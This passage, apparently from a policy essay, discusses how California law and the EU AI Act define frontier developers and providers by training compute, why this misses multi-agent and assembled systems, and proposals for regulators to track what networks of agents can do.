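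The laws count a model's training once, however many copies of it run as a team. A frontier developer will usually have duties for the model already, so this gap is smaller than the one for specialists. But the count stays the same when a customer turns one agent into a team of nine, and that change lowered Mythos Preview's score by 59 points in the sepsis experiment.

A company that only assembles other companies' models may fall outside these rules. In California, a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model, so a large bank that connects ten purchased models isn't one, however high its revenue. In the EU, tuning a model often doesn't change this. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Harvey tuned Kimi K3 for two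 months on about 150 chips, which probably used far less than that.

The AI Act also has rules based on use, which suit compound systems better. A system that screens job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk however little computing went into it. The duties for high-risk systems aren't in force yet, but they will apply to the whole system, not just a model inside it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialized models more than general ones, which they compare to letting a general practitioner operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that turns a general model into a hiring tool takes on the high-risk duties too.

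Regulators could also look at what a whole network of agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no member can complete alone, and watching for clusters of agents that keep working together. A developer can add up the operations in its own training run, but to measure a network's abilities, a regulator would need records from every company whose agents take part.
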